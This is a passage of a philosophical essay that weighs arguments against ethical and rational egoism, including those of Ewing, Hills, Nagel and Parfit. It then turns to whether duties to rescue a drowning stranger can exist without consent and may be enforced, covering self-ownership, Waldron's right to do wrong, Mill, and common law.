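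The Cambridge philosopher A. C. Ewing avoided this mistake. He accepted that your own happiness gives you a reason to act, and objected only to the claim that nothing else does. He argued that even if hurting people never added to your own pleasure, that would not be the main reason it is wrong. An act is wrong simply because it needlessly and intentionally hurts someone, "whether it also hurts me or not". Ewing thought egoism had appealed to so many thinkers because your own happiness is obviously a reason and philosophers like to have a single principle, so they are tempted to fit every other reason under this one.

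Shaver distinguishes two objections. The first is that there are reasons for action besides your own benefit, and the second is that something besides your own benefit sometimes settles what you ought to do. Both use "reason" and "ought" in the same broad sense as the rational egoist, so he can't avoid them by saying he was never talking about morality. The first objection is modest, because to accept it you need only think that the child's drowning gives you some reason to act.

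This kind of objection applies even if egoism gives good advice. Suppose an egoist proved that rescuers always flourish and that people who walk past never do. He would then recommend every rescue that anybody else would, but he would still be wrong about why. Ewing therefore thought that the objection also applied to egoists who count virtue as part of their own good. He suggested that a man who decided everything by its effects on his own character would be a prig and not a saint.

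### Whether this begs the question

The egoist can reply that he has been given no argument. He denies that the child's need is a reason for him to act, and telling him that it is one merely repeats the claim.

Shaver answers that it depends on what the egoist is trying to do. Prichard was criticising philosophers who wanted to defend ordinary morality by showing that it pays. Ordinary morality includes beliefs about *why* we should keep promises and rescue children, so these philosophers could not abandon those beliefs and still claim to have defended it. An egoist who has no interest in defending ordinary morality does not have this problem, but he is then saying nearly everyone is mistaken about something they are very sure of, and he needs an argument for this. Ewing admitted that he could not refute someone who doubted all ordinary moral judgements. He could only "prevent him from refuting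 me" by answering the arguments as they came.

The usual argument for ethical egoism was psychological egoism, the view that people can pursue only their own good. This view is probably false. As Moran (2025) points out in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, people want fame, revenge or twelve-tone music for their own sakes, and it would be arbitrary to deny that they can want another person's good in the same way. Moran adds that a rational egoist can accept this and still say that people who act for any end other than their own good are irrational. But the egoist can't then treat egoism as the obvious starting point, because the claim that only one of the things people care about is worth caring about for its own sake needs as much defence as any other claim about value.

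Alison Hills (2010), in *The Beloved Self*, calls an argument that would prove egoism false the "holy grail" of moral philosophy. According to Cummiskey's (2012) review, she distinguishes ambitious arguments, which use only premises that an egoist would accept, from modest ones, which use premises that ordinary moral people accept but the egoist rejects. She thinks the ambitious arguments all fail because an egoist can adopt most of his opponent's theory. A "Kantian egoist" can agree that rational nature has unconditional worth and conclude that he must always treat humanity as an end *in his own person*. A "virtue egoist" can agree that people should have the virtues that make a life go well, and then list the ones that are best for him.

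A modest argument can start from the premise that I have a reason to help people in need, but equally intelligent and careful people disagree about that premise. If two people add up the same bill and get different totals, neither should insist on being right until they have checked. Perhaps people who disagree about egoism should also suspend judgement. Hills argues that the disagreement goes deeper than it would seem from how few egoists there are, because people accept the premise for different reasons. Utilitarians accept it because helping increases happiness, and Kantians because nobody could will a world without help.

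Hills's solution is that moral people aim at more than knowledge. You might learn from a reliable adviser that something is wrong without understanding why. A good person wants to understand why, and to do the right thing for the right reasons, so she should rely on her own judgement instead of deferring to people who disagree with her. The egoist cares about his life going well, not about being a good moral agent, so Hills thinks that he has no similar reason to rely on his own judgement, and that he is the one who should suspend judgement.

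This argument is ingenious but probably wrong. Shaver imagines a Moral Answers Machine that guarantees you do the right thing when you could not otherwise be sure of doing it. You ought to use it, which suggests that getting the answer right matters more than working it out yourself. If so, disagreement should worry moral people as well. Cummiskey adds that utilitarians care mainly about doing good, and that many religious people think it proper to defer to scholars. A Kantian egoist could also value understanding as much as any other Kantian. Cummiskey also asks how moral people can claim to understand the basis of morality if, as Hills says, every attempt to establish its authority against the egoist has failed.

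Moral people may not need Hills's solution, because the agreement among them is less superficial than she thinks. A utilitarian and a Kantian both believe that the child's death would be bad and that this is part of the reason to save her. Two doctors can likewise agree that a patient needs an operation while disagreeing about what caused the disease. Shaver also points out that egoists are uncommon and that some have relied on psychological egoism, so their disagreement should carry less weight. Someone who already thinks that the child's need is a reason can therefore reasonably continue to think so. But as Shaver admits, the wrong-reason argument offers nothing to an egoist who does not share this belief.

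### Why one person should count for more

The philosopher James Rachels compared egoism to racism in his textbook *The Elements of Moral Philosophy*. He held that we may treat people differently only if some real difference between them justifies it. Racists give more weight to the interests of their own race although no such difference exists. Egoists give more weight to their own interests than to everybody else's, and Rachels asked what difference could justify this. If I think my hunger is a reason to get food, and someone else's hunger is just like mine, it seems arbitrary to ignore hers.

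An egoist may answer that he doesn't claim to be special, since he thinks everyone should look after themselves. This makes him consistent, but a racist who thought every race should favour its own would be consistent too, and would still be drawing an arbitrary line.

An egoist may defend putting himself first by saying that he simply prefers his own welfare. If I like anchovies and hate broccoli, buying anchovies isn't arbitrary. But we don't accept this defense from someone who would rescue only blue-eyed people because he likes them better. The defense also fails to support egoism, because some people care more about a child's welfare than their own. If preferences decide the matter, these people have more reason to look after the child than themselves.

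A better answer is that some reasons need no further justification. If you say you helped people because they have blue eyes, others will want to know why that matters. They usually won't if you say you did something because it made you better off. This seems true, and it shows that your own benefit is a reason to act. But nobody asks why it matters that a child would have drowned either, so your own benefit isn't the only such reason.

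Sidgwick thought the difference between persons itself justified giving one's own good special weight. He wrote that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that each person is concerned with the quality of their own life in an important sense in which they are not concerned with anyone else's. He did not see how anyone could prove that this distinction should not affect a person's ultimate aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that utilitarians also accept the facts he had in mind, such as that each person has separate memories and a separate history. These facts do not seem to settle what anyone ought to do.

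Still, Sidgwick was surely right that my own life is not just one life among many to me, because I am the one who has to live it. The comparison with racism misses this, and it also misses other ties between people. We don't think a mother is like a racist because she feeds her own children first. Broad thought ordinary morality was a "self-referential altruism", neither egoistic nor impartial, in which each of us owes most to our parents, children, friends and benefactors, and less to those who are merely fellow sentient beings. But even this leaves strangers with some claim. Sidgwick's distinction can explain why I may count myself for more than a stranger, but not why I may count the stranger for nothing.

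The American philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to show that everyone has a reason to relieve pain, no matter who feels it. If you touch a hot stove, how the pain feels is reason enough to pull your hand away. That reason does not seem to depend on the pain being yours. Someone else's burn feels just as bad to them, so you have a reason to relieve it too. If this argument is right, it refutes rational egoism as well as ethical egoism, because it concerns what gives anyone a reason to act.

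The egoist can say that the badness of a pain is only half of the reason to act, and that the other half is that the pain is his. Prichard held a view with a similar structure. Shaver's *Prichard's Arguments against Ideal Utilitarianism* quotes his claim that every moral principle mentions both a good thing that an action will produce and a definite relation the agent has to someone. For Prichard that could be a relation to another person, so his view doesn't by itself support egoism. An egoist could borrow it and allow only a person's relation to himself, but he would then need to explain why the other relations don't count.

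In *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, Stuart Rachels (2002) examines several arguments that he finds in Nagel's work and concludes that all but one "fail utterly". The exception is an argument from introspection. When I attend to my own pain, I seem to have a reason to end it that has nothing to do with the pain's being mine. Rachels thinks this gives some grounds for rejecting egoism. Those grounds may be thin, because I have only ever inspected my own pain and have no other kind to compare it with. Still, it is hard to believe that anyone in agony thinks the pain is bad *because* it is his.

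### Neutral about times, partial about people

Rational egoists think that it makes no difference in itself when in your life something good happens, but that it makes all the difference whether it happens to you or to someone else. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit attacked this view by questioning whether anybody could defend both claims at once.

Suppose a man of thirty can pay into a pension but doesn't care whether he is comfortable at seventy. According to rational egoism, he should pay, because his life as a whole will go better. He might ask why he should give up something he wants now for the sake of desires he doesn't have. The egoist may reply that only the amount of good matters, not when it comes. But an impartialist can then ask why it should matter who gets it. If the egoist says instead that reasons depend on a person's own point of view,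 the man can answer that his point of view is the one he has now. On what Parfit called the present-aim theory, he has most reason to do whatever best satisfies his present desires.

Bertrand Russell argued in 1910 that if good is worth pursuing at all, it hardly matters who enjoys it. He compared a man who cares only about himself to a man who on Sundays thinks only of his welfare on future Sundays.

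An egoist can reply that the man of seventy will be the same person. He will get back what he gave up at thirty, whereas the child's gains cannot compensate you for what you lose by rescuing her. This is a good reply if identity over time is what matters, but Parfit argued that it isn't. Imagine that surgeons put half of your brain into one body and half into another, and that both people wake up with your memories, character and aims. You would care about both of them much as you care about your own future. But they cannot both be you, because they are two people with separate lives. So you must care because of the memories, character and aims that connect you with them. These connections may be weak between a man of thirty and the same man at seventy, and he may have some of them with other people now.

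The egoist can reply that people care about a chain of such connections. The man of seventy may have forgotten being thirty, but he remembers being fifty, and at fifty he remembered being thirty. The chain also reaches each of the two people who received half of your brain, but not the child. Parfit could answer that a chain is not always enough, because some young people dread becoming someone they would now dislike and see no reason to care specially about that future person. Others do care, so these cases are unlikely to settle the argument.

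Even if Parfit is right about identity, you share no memories or aims with a child you have never seen, so his argument gives you no reason to rescue her. It does undermine the impression that egoism is the least any reasonable person must believe, and that morality has to prove whatever it adds. Someone who believes in a reason only if he already feels moved by it should also doubt that he has any reason to save for his old age, and an egoist cannot accept that doubt.

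Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), try to undermine egoism in another way. They argue that believing in egoism helps people to survive and reproduce whether or not it is true, so the fact that it seems true on reflection is no evidence for it. They think utilitarianism escapes this objection because believing in it has no such advantage. But natural selection favours people who look after their relatives, such as a mother who dies saving several of her children. According to egoism, she should die only if that were better for her than living. If evolution has implanted any belief about reasons, it is more likely to be that we should put our families first. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that egoism is much closer to this belief than utilitarianism is, but it isn't clear why being close to a suspect belief should discredit egoism. Hooker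 (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, also rejects their argument against egoism.

### Five hundred lives for a dime

Huemer describes a case in which you could kill five hundred people for a net gain of a dime. He argues that egoism implies you should kill them, that you should not, and that egoism is therefore false. The argument is valid and doesn't depend on any theory of value or identity. Its first premise follows from the definition of egoism, so an egoist has to reject the second premise or show that the case could never arise.

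The benefit in the example is what remains after subtracting any guilt, fear and punishment, so it does not help to say that murderers usually suffer for their crime. The example is far-fetched, but Ewing imagined a less far-fetched one, in which a dying man would be happiest if he took revenge on somebody. He will not live long enough to regret it or suffer for it.

In *Omitting Practical Wisdom* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Badhwar finds an Aristotelian kind of egoism in Rand. An egoist of this kind could say that someone who killed for his own benefit would not be living well, so the benefit would never be real. But if a man doesn't want to help others, and this isn't due to any false belief, it seems odd to insist that he would be better off if he did. The reply also has the problem of the gouty toes, since the killing would be wrong only because it spoiled the killer's life.

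The remaining option is to accept the conclusion. Huemer grants that an egoist can do this, since people can keep any belief if they accept enough absurd consequences. The egoist may point out that other theories have absurd consequences too. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians notes that some forms of utilitarianism imply that we should torture people to satisfy sadists. That criticism is fair, but a utilitarian at least has to count the victims' pain and show that a greater gain outweighs it. For an egoist the five hundred deaths count for nothing, so the dime has nothing to outweigh. Most people are more certain that those deaths matter than they are of any premise used to support egoism.

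### Retreating to rational egoism

A rational egoist, unlike an ethical egoist, can agree that killing the five hundred would be monstrous and morally wrong, and maintain only that you would have most reason to do it. Several of the objections, including Prichard's and the one about public morality, therefore count against egoism only when it is a claim about what is *morally* right.

But in retreating, the egoist gives up the claim that it is right to leave the child in the river, and says only that it is sensible. He must still say that a child's death, or five hundred deaths, would give him no reason of any kind to act differently. Ewing's and Nagel's objections apply fully to this claim.

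Rational egoism also has a rival in the instrumental theory of rationality, on which you have most reason to do whatever best satisfies your preferences, whatever they are. If you care about the child for her own sake, this theory gives you a reason to save her even if you will be worse off. A rational egoist must deny this and say that wanting an ice cream because you would enjoy it gives you a reason to act, but wanting a child to live does not, unless her survival would benefit you. The instrumental theory seems more reasonable, and it is the natural alternative for anyone who was attracted to egoism because it respects what people actually want.

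However, the instrumental theory does not show that the child's need is a reason *by itself*. If you don't care about her, and saving her would serve none of your other aims, the theory implies that you have no reason to save her. So egoism can be false even if her need is not a reason for everyone.

The best evidence that another person's need is a reason for everyone to act comes from what caring is like. Someone who wants to save the child from the river normally wants to because he thinks she is worth saving, not the other way round. If he could take a pill that would stop him caring, he would expect it to stop him noticing the reason for going in, not to remove that reason. This does not prove that he is right, since people can be wrong about what they value and why. But the instrumental theorist, like the egoist, has to explain why the reason seems to lie in the child and not in the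 person looking at her.

### Counting for something and coming first

Even if the child's need is a reason to save her, it may not be a reason to save her however much you would lose. Ross used the term "prima facie duty" for something that counts in favour of an action but that other considerations may outweigh. You could accept that her need counts and still believe that your own interests always outweigh it. Shaver describes "veto egoists", who think that an action can be rational only if nothing else would be better for you. For them, a stranger's need could at most decide between two actions that were equally good for you, and getting your clothes wet might be enough to rule out the rescue. This view is hard to believe, but you can't refute it just by showing that her need is *some* reason. You also have to compare what is at stake for her with what is at stake for you.

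None of the arguments against egoism leads to strict altruism. The arguments of Nagel and James Rachels lead at most to impartialism. If a pain is equally bad whoever feels it, you have no more reason to ignore your own than to ignore a stranger's.

Broad noticed that common sense condemns pure egoism as grossly immoral but calls pure altruism merely quixotic. He thought we do this for a practical reason, since most people are too selfish and it does no harm if a few err in the other direction. But he pointed out that pure altruism can require you to give up a great deal of your own wellbeing so that others gain only slightly more than they would have if you had given up much less. A drowning child's need is a reason to save her, but that doesn't give you a reason to live as a pure altruist, even if you admire someone who does.

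## Duties nobody agreed to, and whether help may be enforced

A child's need can be a reason to save her even if you do not owe her a rescue. People who value their independence often agree that saving her would be good, and most of them would do it, but they think a free adult owes others only what he has agreed to do for them. George H. Smith, who defended Rand's picture of altruism by pointing to Comte, takes nearly this view in Liberty Matters' *Do We have a Moral Obligation to Help Other People*. He was answering Nicholas Buccola, who had agreed with the abolitionist Frederick Douglass that everyone has a general duty to bring the world closer to justice.

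Smith thinks our only natural duty to others is not to violate their rights. Any duty to do something for them comes from a voluntary agreement. If I promise to help a friend move house, I have a duty to turn up, but if I never promised, I have no such duty. By the same reasoning, nobody had a duty to join the campaign against slavery, though anyone who loved freedom would naturally take an interest in it. Most abolitionists did think it was their duty, which Smith attributes to their religion, since many were evangelical Christians who saw slavery primarily as a sin. He thinks this also explains why they campaigned to ban alcohol, which seems inconsistent with believing that people own themselves.

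Smith is right that many good acts are not duties, and his account fits ordinary favours well. But knowing where the abolitionists got their belief does not tell us whether it was true. Suppose a fugitive asks a farmer which road the slave-catchers took. The farmer has violated nobody's rights and never agreed to help, so on Smith's view he may refuse to answer. Most people, whatever their religion, would think he had treated the fugitive very badly. Smith also hesitates over one of his own cases, allowing that I might feel obliged to help my friend move if she had once helped me. If that feeling is correct, at least one positive duty does not come from an agreement, since she and I made none.

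### Why consent cannot come first

Smith keeps one duty that nobody chose, the duty to respect other people's sovereignty. He needs it because a person's sovereignty would otherwise protect them only against people who had agreed to respect it.

Even the duty to keep agreements cannot come from an agreement. If I must keep my promise to Anna only because I once promised to keep my promises, I need a reason to keep that earlier promise, and no further promise will supply it.

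So "I never agreed to it" counts no more against a duty to help the stranger than against the duty not to push the stranger into the river. Smith still has to explain why, without any agreement, people owe it to each other not to do harm but don't owe each other help.

One answer is that negative duties never conflict. You can leave everyone alone at once by sitting still, but you cannot help everyone who needs help. This is a good argument against a duty to help everybody, but a weak one against a duty to help someone in front of you when nobody else can and it would be easy, because you will rarely meet two such people at the same moment. Sitting still is also not always enough to avoid harming someone. *Getting Self-Ownership in View* (Long, 2019) gives the example of a driver who has to turn the steering wheel to avoid running somebody over. Long defends self-ownership but accepts that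 the pedestrian's negative right here produces a positive one.

Another answer is that negative duties leave people free to get on with their lives, while positive duties take up their time and effort. This is usually true, but a negative duty can demand more than a positive one. A man dying of thirst beside a fenced well would have to die to respect the owner's property, while someone making an easy rescue may only get their trousers wet.

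The legal philosopher Michael Moore relies on the difference between making the world worse and failing to make it better. Freeman's *Criminal Liability and the Duty to Aid the Distressed* describes how Moore discusses James Rachels's example of two uncles. One drowns his young nephew in the bath to inherit the boy's fortune. The other, with the same motive, finds his nephew drowning and lets him die. Moore thinks the first uncle does much more wrong. He may be right, but Freeman points out that if negative duties always outweighed positive ones, stealing the boy's purse would be worse than letting him drown. Moore himself believes that a passer-by has a moral duty to throw a rope to a drowning child. The distinction may explain why killing is worse than letting die, but it doesn't explain how letting someone die could not be wrong when saving them would be easy.

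A defender of consent might appeal to the agreement that reasonable people *would* make, rather than to actual agreement. Everyone has good reason to accept a rule against violence, so it binds even those who never accepted it. But anyone might end up in the river, which is why Gauthier's cooperators had reason to accept a practice of rescue. If hypothetical agreement is enough to support a rule against pushing people in, it probably also supports a rule to pull them out.

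### An argument against consent from autonomy

Consent theorists hold that a state has rightful authority only over people who have agreed to its rule. The standard objection, from David Hume, is that almost nobody has agreed, so no existing state would be legitimate. Some consent theorists accept that result. In *Social Anarchism*, Spafford (2023) holds that people have to obey the state's laws only if they have consented to do so. He combines this with self-ownership and with Locke's condition that anyone who claims natural resources must leave "enough and as good" for others.

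Hume's objection cannot persuade a convinced anarchist, so Matthias Brinkmann tries another in "Autonomy and Legitimacy", an article in *The Philosophical Review*. According to a summary from the University of Maryland's *Normative Philosophy Seminar* (2026), he traces the apparent importance of consent to the value of individual autonomy, and argues that on almost any plausible understanding of that value, we should reject consent theory.

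People could have autonomy without consenting to the state they live under, and they could also lose it by consent. If autonomy means having a decent range of lives to choose from, a state that nobody agreed to may protect that range better than no state would. If it means not being at other people's mercy, courts can secure it for me without my asking, and I can lose it by agreeing to put myself in somebody's power. If it means judging for myself, I can do that under a law I never voted for.

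A consent theorist can answer that we should respect autonomy rather than promote it, so nobody may override my choice even to give me more choices later. But this depends on which choices are mine. Anna does not need my consent to marry Ben, even if the marriage ruins my hopes. We need to know what a person has authority over before we can tell when their consent is required. Self-ownership is the best-known account of that authority.

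### Owning yourself

John Locke wrote in 1689 that "every man has a property in his own person". Robert Nozick, who rejected Rand's argument for egoism but shared much of her politics, gave the idea its best-known modern form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought of rights as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of reducing the number of rights violations.

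In *Personal sovereignty and our moral rights to non-interference*, Burri (2016) uses a trolley case to show why it can seem odd that rights forbid killing one person to prevent more killings. A killer has tied five people to a track and sent a trolley towards them. You can stop it only by pushing a massive man off a bridge into its path. If killing is bad and rights exist to prevent it, one killing should be better than five, yet most people think you must not push him. Frances Kamm, developing a suggestion of Nozick's, replies that rights express how much a person matters and do not exist to reduce the number of bad events. If you must not push the man, then nobody may use any of us in that way, and this remains true of the five people even if the killer succeeds.

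Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, explains the attraction of self-ownership before criticising it. On this view, the state may not take your kidney and give it to someone who needs it more, because it is yours. Nobody has to work out how much good the kidney would do elsewhere, just as nobody has to work out whether your neighbour would get more use from your car. The same reason covers what you smoke and whom you sleep with. Libertarians extend it to earnings, and Nozick thought taxing earnings was on a par with forced labour. Self-ownership also seems to rule out a duty of aid, such as a duty to pull a drowning person from the water, since owners may leave their property idle and your arms belong to you.

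Ownership protects trivial things as firmly as important ones, which is a problem for the theory. Nozick accepted that stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. Sobel imagines that driving, flying, mowing lawns and making toasters release a pollutant whose only effect is to give people a mild itch once a year. Because people own their skin, irritating it without their permission violates their rights. If the size of the harm makes no difference, justifying each itch takes as much social good as justifying the theft of a spare kidney. Sobel concludes that the theory would shut down much of the world's economy and perhaps forbid most uses of fire. Nozick saw this danger, and wrote that such a society "would ill fit a picture of a free society". The duty not to interfere would then take away people's freedom, which is the usual complaint against duties to help.

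Nozick's solution was to let people cross each other's boundaries if they pay adequate compensation. That may deal with the itch, though finding and paying everyone who itched might well be more trouble than the itching. But if payment makes a crossing permissible, somebody could take my kidney as long as they compensated me. Nozick wanted to prohibit acts that people would fear even if they expected compensation, and this covers kidney theft. But that prohibition depends on people's fear of losing a kidney, whereas the original explanation was simply that the kidney is mine.

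Sobel advises believers in self-ownership to admit that smaller infringements need less good to justify them. This would allow people to use lawnmowers, but it would mean giving up the simple argument that made the theory attractive. And once a large enough benefit to others can justify a small intrusion on one person, it is hard to think of a better example than making someone get their clothes wet to save a life.

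### Owning yourself and still owing help

Perhaps the believer can define self-ownership more carefully and keep the conclusion about rescue. Spafford (2022), in *Self-Ownership and the Duty to Assist*, argues that this cannot work. Libertarians want four things from the thesis:

1. It should give everyone the same rights to begin with.
2. Those rights should be the strongest possible rights of ownership.
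3. It should be determinate, so that we can tell what the rights are.
4. It should explain why nobody has a duty to assist, benefit or rescue others.

Spafford contends that the first three are compatible only if owning your body gives you a right to *include* it in your actions, not a permission to perform them. If I own a car, I don't need to ask anyone before using it for a journey that I may make anyway. But owning it does not entitle me to make any journey I like, such as driving away from an accident. Likewise, owning my legs means that I may use them for a walk if the walk is otherwise all right. It does not settle whether I may walk past a drowning child. On this view, the fourth must be dropped.

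A libertarian could give up one of the other three instead. Determinacy looks the easiest to give up, because most moral principles are vague at the edges. But someone who admits that self-ownership has no definite content can no longer say that it clearly rules out a duty of aid.

In *Duty-Sensitive Self-Ownership*, Bryan (2020) openly accepts that people can have a duty to help others without having agreed to it. He considers interfering with Andy to save Alice. A strict believer in self-ownership may insist that you must not even bump into Andy against his will, but Bryan says he has trouble imagining a first principle more plausible than the claim that you may do so to save a million lives. On his account, the interference is justified because Andy himself has a duty to Alice. Your own duty to her would not be enough, just as a contract to deliver a parcel to her by noon would not give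 you the right to shove Andy aside on the way.

The rival explanation is that you may interfere with Andy whenever the benefits are large enough compared with what he loses. Bryan objects that this makes it hard to rule out interfering with people for their own good, since the benefit of stopping Andy from ruining his health may be just as large as the benefit of saving Alice. Bryan thinks Andy has a right to destroy himself, even though doing so may be wrong, because stopping him would not enforce any duty he has to others. This matches what many people want from sovereignty. They do not want strangers to run their lives, but they also think that someone who could easily have saved a child should be held to account for not doing so.

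Bryan's view also has a precedent in Locke, whom Nozick treated as his starting point. Locke wrote that charity gives a person in extreme want a title to another's surplus. The implications of Bryan's view depend entirely on which enforceable duties people have. If there is no duty of aid, it gives the same results as strict self-ownership, and if there is a very large one, self-ownership leaves people little. The view therefore does not establish a duty to rescue, but it does mean that self-ownership does not rule out such a duty.

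The American philosopher Ann Cudd questions whether the person libertarians describe could own anything. She objects that the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard reasoned from a Robinson Crusoe alone on an island. In "Connected Self-Ownership and Our Obligations to Others" (2019), she argues that owners must have thoughts and intentions, and that these require language and shared norms, which people get from others. A self-owner is therefore connected to others from the beginning. Cudd concludes that we have some unchosen obligations to support the connections that allow people to become autonomous.

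Long defends the use of Crusoe by comparing it to the way economists sometimes imagine an economy in which prices never change, to help them tell profit from interest, without supposing that one exists. Long also denies that depending on others conflicts with being distinct from them. That seems right, since a violinist owes her skill to her teachers and still decides where to play. Like Comte's argument from debt, Cudd's argument does not explain why I would owe help to a drowning stranger who never taught me to speak. But she asks for much less than Comte did, and it is reasonable that people who needed an upbringing to become independent should help others get one.

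Thrasher (2020), in *Self-Ownership as Personal Sovereignty*, wants to keep self-ownership but compare it to a state's rights over its territory instead of to property rights. He argues that this avoids the traditional objections. The comparison with a state helps with the itch, because a country can keep foreign soldiers out without treating all smoke that drifts across its border as an invasion. A sovereign can also have duties it never accepted. International lawyers generally hold that a newly independent state must observe customary rules it had no part in making.

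States also have the right to defend their borders, which suggests that personal sovereignty should include a right to enforce one's rights. Burri agrees, remarking that newborn babies are inviolable but that it would be odd to call beings sovereign if nobody could ever rightfully defend them. Michael Otsuka goes much further, suggesting that people might be *more* sovereign overall if they could make some use of innocent bystanders to protect themselves from attack, even injuring a bystander, though not killing him, to save somebody from murder. If that were right, and a murderer had thrown the stranger into the river, the stranger's own sovereignty might allow others to force you to rescue him. Burri replies that the right to enforce does not extend to innocent third parties, because otherwise a person's authority over his own territory would include authority over mine. Similarly, a country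 would not become more sovereign in any familiar sense if it could conscript its neutral neighbours.

### Whether need gives a claim on your body

Cécile Fabre, a political philosopher, takes the opposite side from Nozick in *Whose Body Is It Anyway?* (2006). She starts from a belief most supporters of the welfare state share, that people who lack what they need for a minimally flourishing life have a claim of justice on the surplus of people who have more than they need. Fabre sees no reason to apply this to money but not to body parts. People no more deserve their healthy kidneys than they deserve a rich father, and someone with failing kidneys may need a transplant more urgently than a poor man needs cash. She argues that if the state may tax incomes to help the poor, it may in principle require organs for the sick, from the dead and in some cases from the living. It may also require a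 period of service. Those required to help must still be able to lead a minimally flourishing life themselves.

The argument is uncomfortable because each step is reasonable. Nozick would reject the first step and say that the state may take neither income nor kidneys. Supporters of taxation need to explain why it may take income but not kidneys, and they cannot rely only on how much people mind, since some people mind taxes a great deal.

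Thrasher (2025), in *A Body of One's Own*, answers by asking where such a duty would end. He reads Fabre as extending it from organs and labour even to sexual services, and he combines this with the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that citizens should take the demands of equality to heart and not leave them to the law. Suppose that people have not even minimal rights over their bodies, that need can create a claim to somebody else's body, and that good citizens are willing to meet such claims. Then rape is no longer a wrongful taking, because the victim had no right to withhold what the rapist took. Since this is monstrous, Thrasher concludes that people must have at least a minimal kind of self-ownership, which forbids the compelled use of another's person.

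Fabre's defenders could make an exception for sex on the ground that forced sex is traumatic. Thrasher objects that such exceptions either are arbitrary or reintroduce rights over the body under another name. A woman who is sexually assaulted while unconscious and never finds out suffers no trauma, yet the assault is a terrible wrong. The obvious explanation is that it was her body and she had not consented. This is a very good reason to believe in some kind of bodily sovereignty that does not depend on how much harm the intrusion does.

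It is less clear that the principle should cover every compelled use of a person. A jury summons obliges someone to sit in a room for a week, and nobody thinks that resembles rape. If Thrasher's principle forbids the summons, it seems too strong, and if it allows the summons, it may also allow the law to require an easy rescue. Thrasher leaves room for redistributing external goods, so a town could tax its residents to pay a lifeguard, who would have agreed to make rescues. That would be a good policy anyway, but it wouldn't help a stranger who falls into a river where there is no lifeguard.

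### A right to do wrong

The discussion so far has mostly been about whether you have a duty to help. Whether others may force you to help is a separate question, but people often confuse the two. Some deny the duty because they fear compulsion, while others believe in the duty and assume that the law should enforce it.

In "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron separated the question of whether an act is wrong from the question of whether others may prevent it. In one example, a man wins a fortune in a lottery, spends it on racehorses and champagne, and refuses to give anything to a desperately deserving charity. He can be acting wrongly and still have a right to spend his money as he likes, because having that right means that others must not stop him. Waldron thought that rights would be worth little if they covered only choices that are morally correct or indifferent.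 In his view, rights exist to protect people's decisions on matters that shape their lives, and people can go seriously wrong in those decisions.

Long makes the same point about self-ownership. Someone may have a right to publish Nazi pamphlets, meaning that others must not use force to stop him, and publishing them may still be wrong. Likewise, owning yourself gives you a right to refuse to help, but it does not make your refusal permissible. This position is more attractive than Smith's because someone who holds it can condemn the farmer who would not answer the fugitive, and can believe in a duty to rescue as strong as Kant's, provided that nobody enforces it.

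Long argues that nobody may force you to help others. He defines self-ownership as freedom from coercion for as long as you respect other people's self-ownership. If you could be fined for not rescuing strangers, leaving others alone would no longer be enough to keep you free from coercion, so you would not be a self-owner. The reasoning is valid but depends on the definition. Bryan could define self-ownership as freedom from coercion for as long as you respect others *and* perform your enforceable duties. Choosing between the definitions amounts to deciding whether any duty of aid is enforceable.

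On Long's view, nobody may be forced to perform a personal service, even one he has agreed to perform. Nozick thought people could sell themselves into slavery, but Long denies this because he thinks a person cannot hand over his authority over himself. He extends this to ordinary services. If I pay you fifty dollars to mow my lawn and you don't do it, you owe me the fifty dollars and something for my inconvenience, but nobody may force you to mow. By the same reasoning, a lifeguard who stays in his chair while a swimmer drowns would owe damages to whoever had paid him, but nobody would have had the right to force him into the water.

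Long also makes a concession that may be larger than he intends. He grants that the rule against aggression needs interpreting. In an emergency, when the threat is great and the use is "temporary and minimal", he thinks it may be enough to compensate an owner afterwards for using his property without consent. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a well-known example, in which a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to stay alive. Long adds that moral considerations also help to determine the boundaries of the person. If so, the same reasoning seems to cover an easy rescue, where the threat is great and the use of your body is temporary and minimal. Someone who made you wade in to rescue someone and then paid for your dry-cleaning would be in much the same position as the hiker.

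Moore believes a passer-by who does not throw the child the rope does wrong, but he doubts that the law should punish him, because we value a person's "liberty to make the wrong choice". Freeman thinks a liberty to do wrong has no moral value. He also asks why it should excuse only people who fail to help, since laws against theft and assault take it away too.

Freeman goes too far in saying that such a liberty is never worth anything. If the state punished every unkind vote and selfish purchase, people would behave better in some ways but have much less of a life of their own. But Waldron's reason for protecting wrong choices applies to some more than others. Choosing a career, a religion or a cause to support shapes a life in a way that refusing to get wet to save a drowning person does not, and few people would say they needed that option to be themselves. The right to do wrong is therefore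 a strong objection to forcing people to be charitable but a weak one to requiring the easiest rescues.

### Mill on compelling a rescue

Mill's rule that society may use compulsion only to prevent harm to others allows more compulsion than it seems to. Shortly after stating it in *On Liberty*, he lists positive acts that society may rightfully compel, such as giving evidence in court and bearing a fair share of the common defence. He adds acts of individual beneficence, "such as saving a fellow-creature's life", and protecting the defenceless against ill-usage. Society may hold people responsible for not doing these things when it is obviously their duty to do them.

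Mill's reason was that a person can cause evil to others by inaction as well as by action. He does not need to rebut the objection that the onlooker causes nothing, since the stranger would have drowned even if nobody had been there. His principle permits compulsion to *prevent* harm, and a rescue prevents harm whoever or whatever caused it. But if preventing harm were sufficient, society could compel almost any sacrifice, which is presumably why he also required an obvious duty.

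Mill was also cautious about enforcing help. He wrote that holding people answerable for doing evil is the rule, and holding them answerable for not preventing it is the exception. He thought society should sometimes leave even a clear duty to conscience, either because people would do better without compulsion or because compulsion would cause worse evils than it prevented. These objections are practical. For example, a law requiring help might lead frightened onlookers to slip away before anyone could identify them. Unlike Long, Mill did not think that sovereignty over one's own body and mind ruled out enforcing such duties.

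### What the law requires

Most English-speaking countries inherited the common law, under which people generally have no duty to rescue a stranger, even when it would be safe and easy. Freeman lists the exceptions. Parents must help their small children, spouses must help each other, and employers must help their employees. Lifeguards, doctors and railway gatemen have professional duties, and anyone who begins to look after a person in trouble must keep helping.

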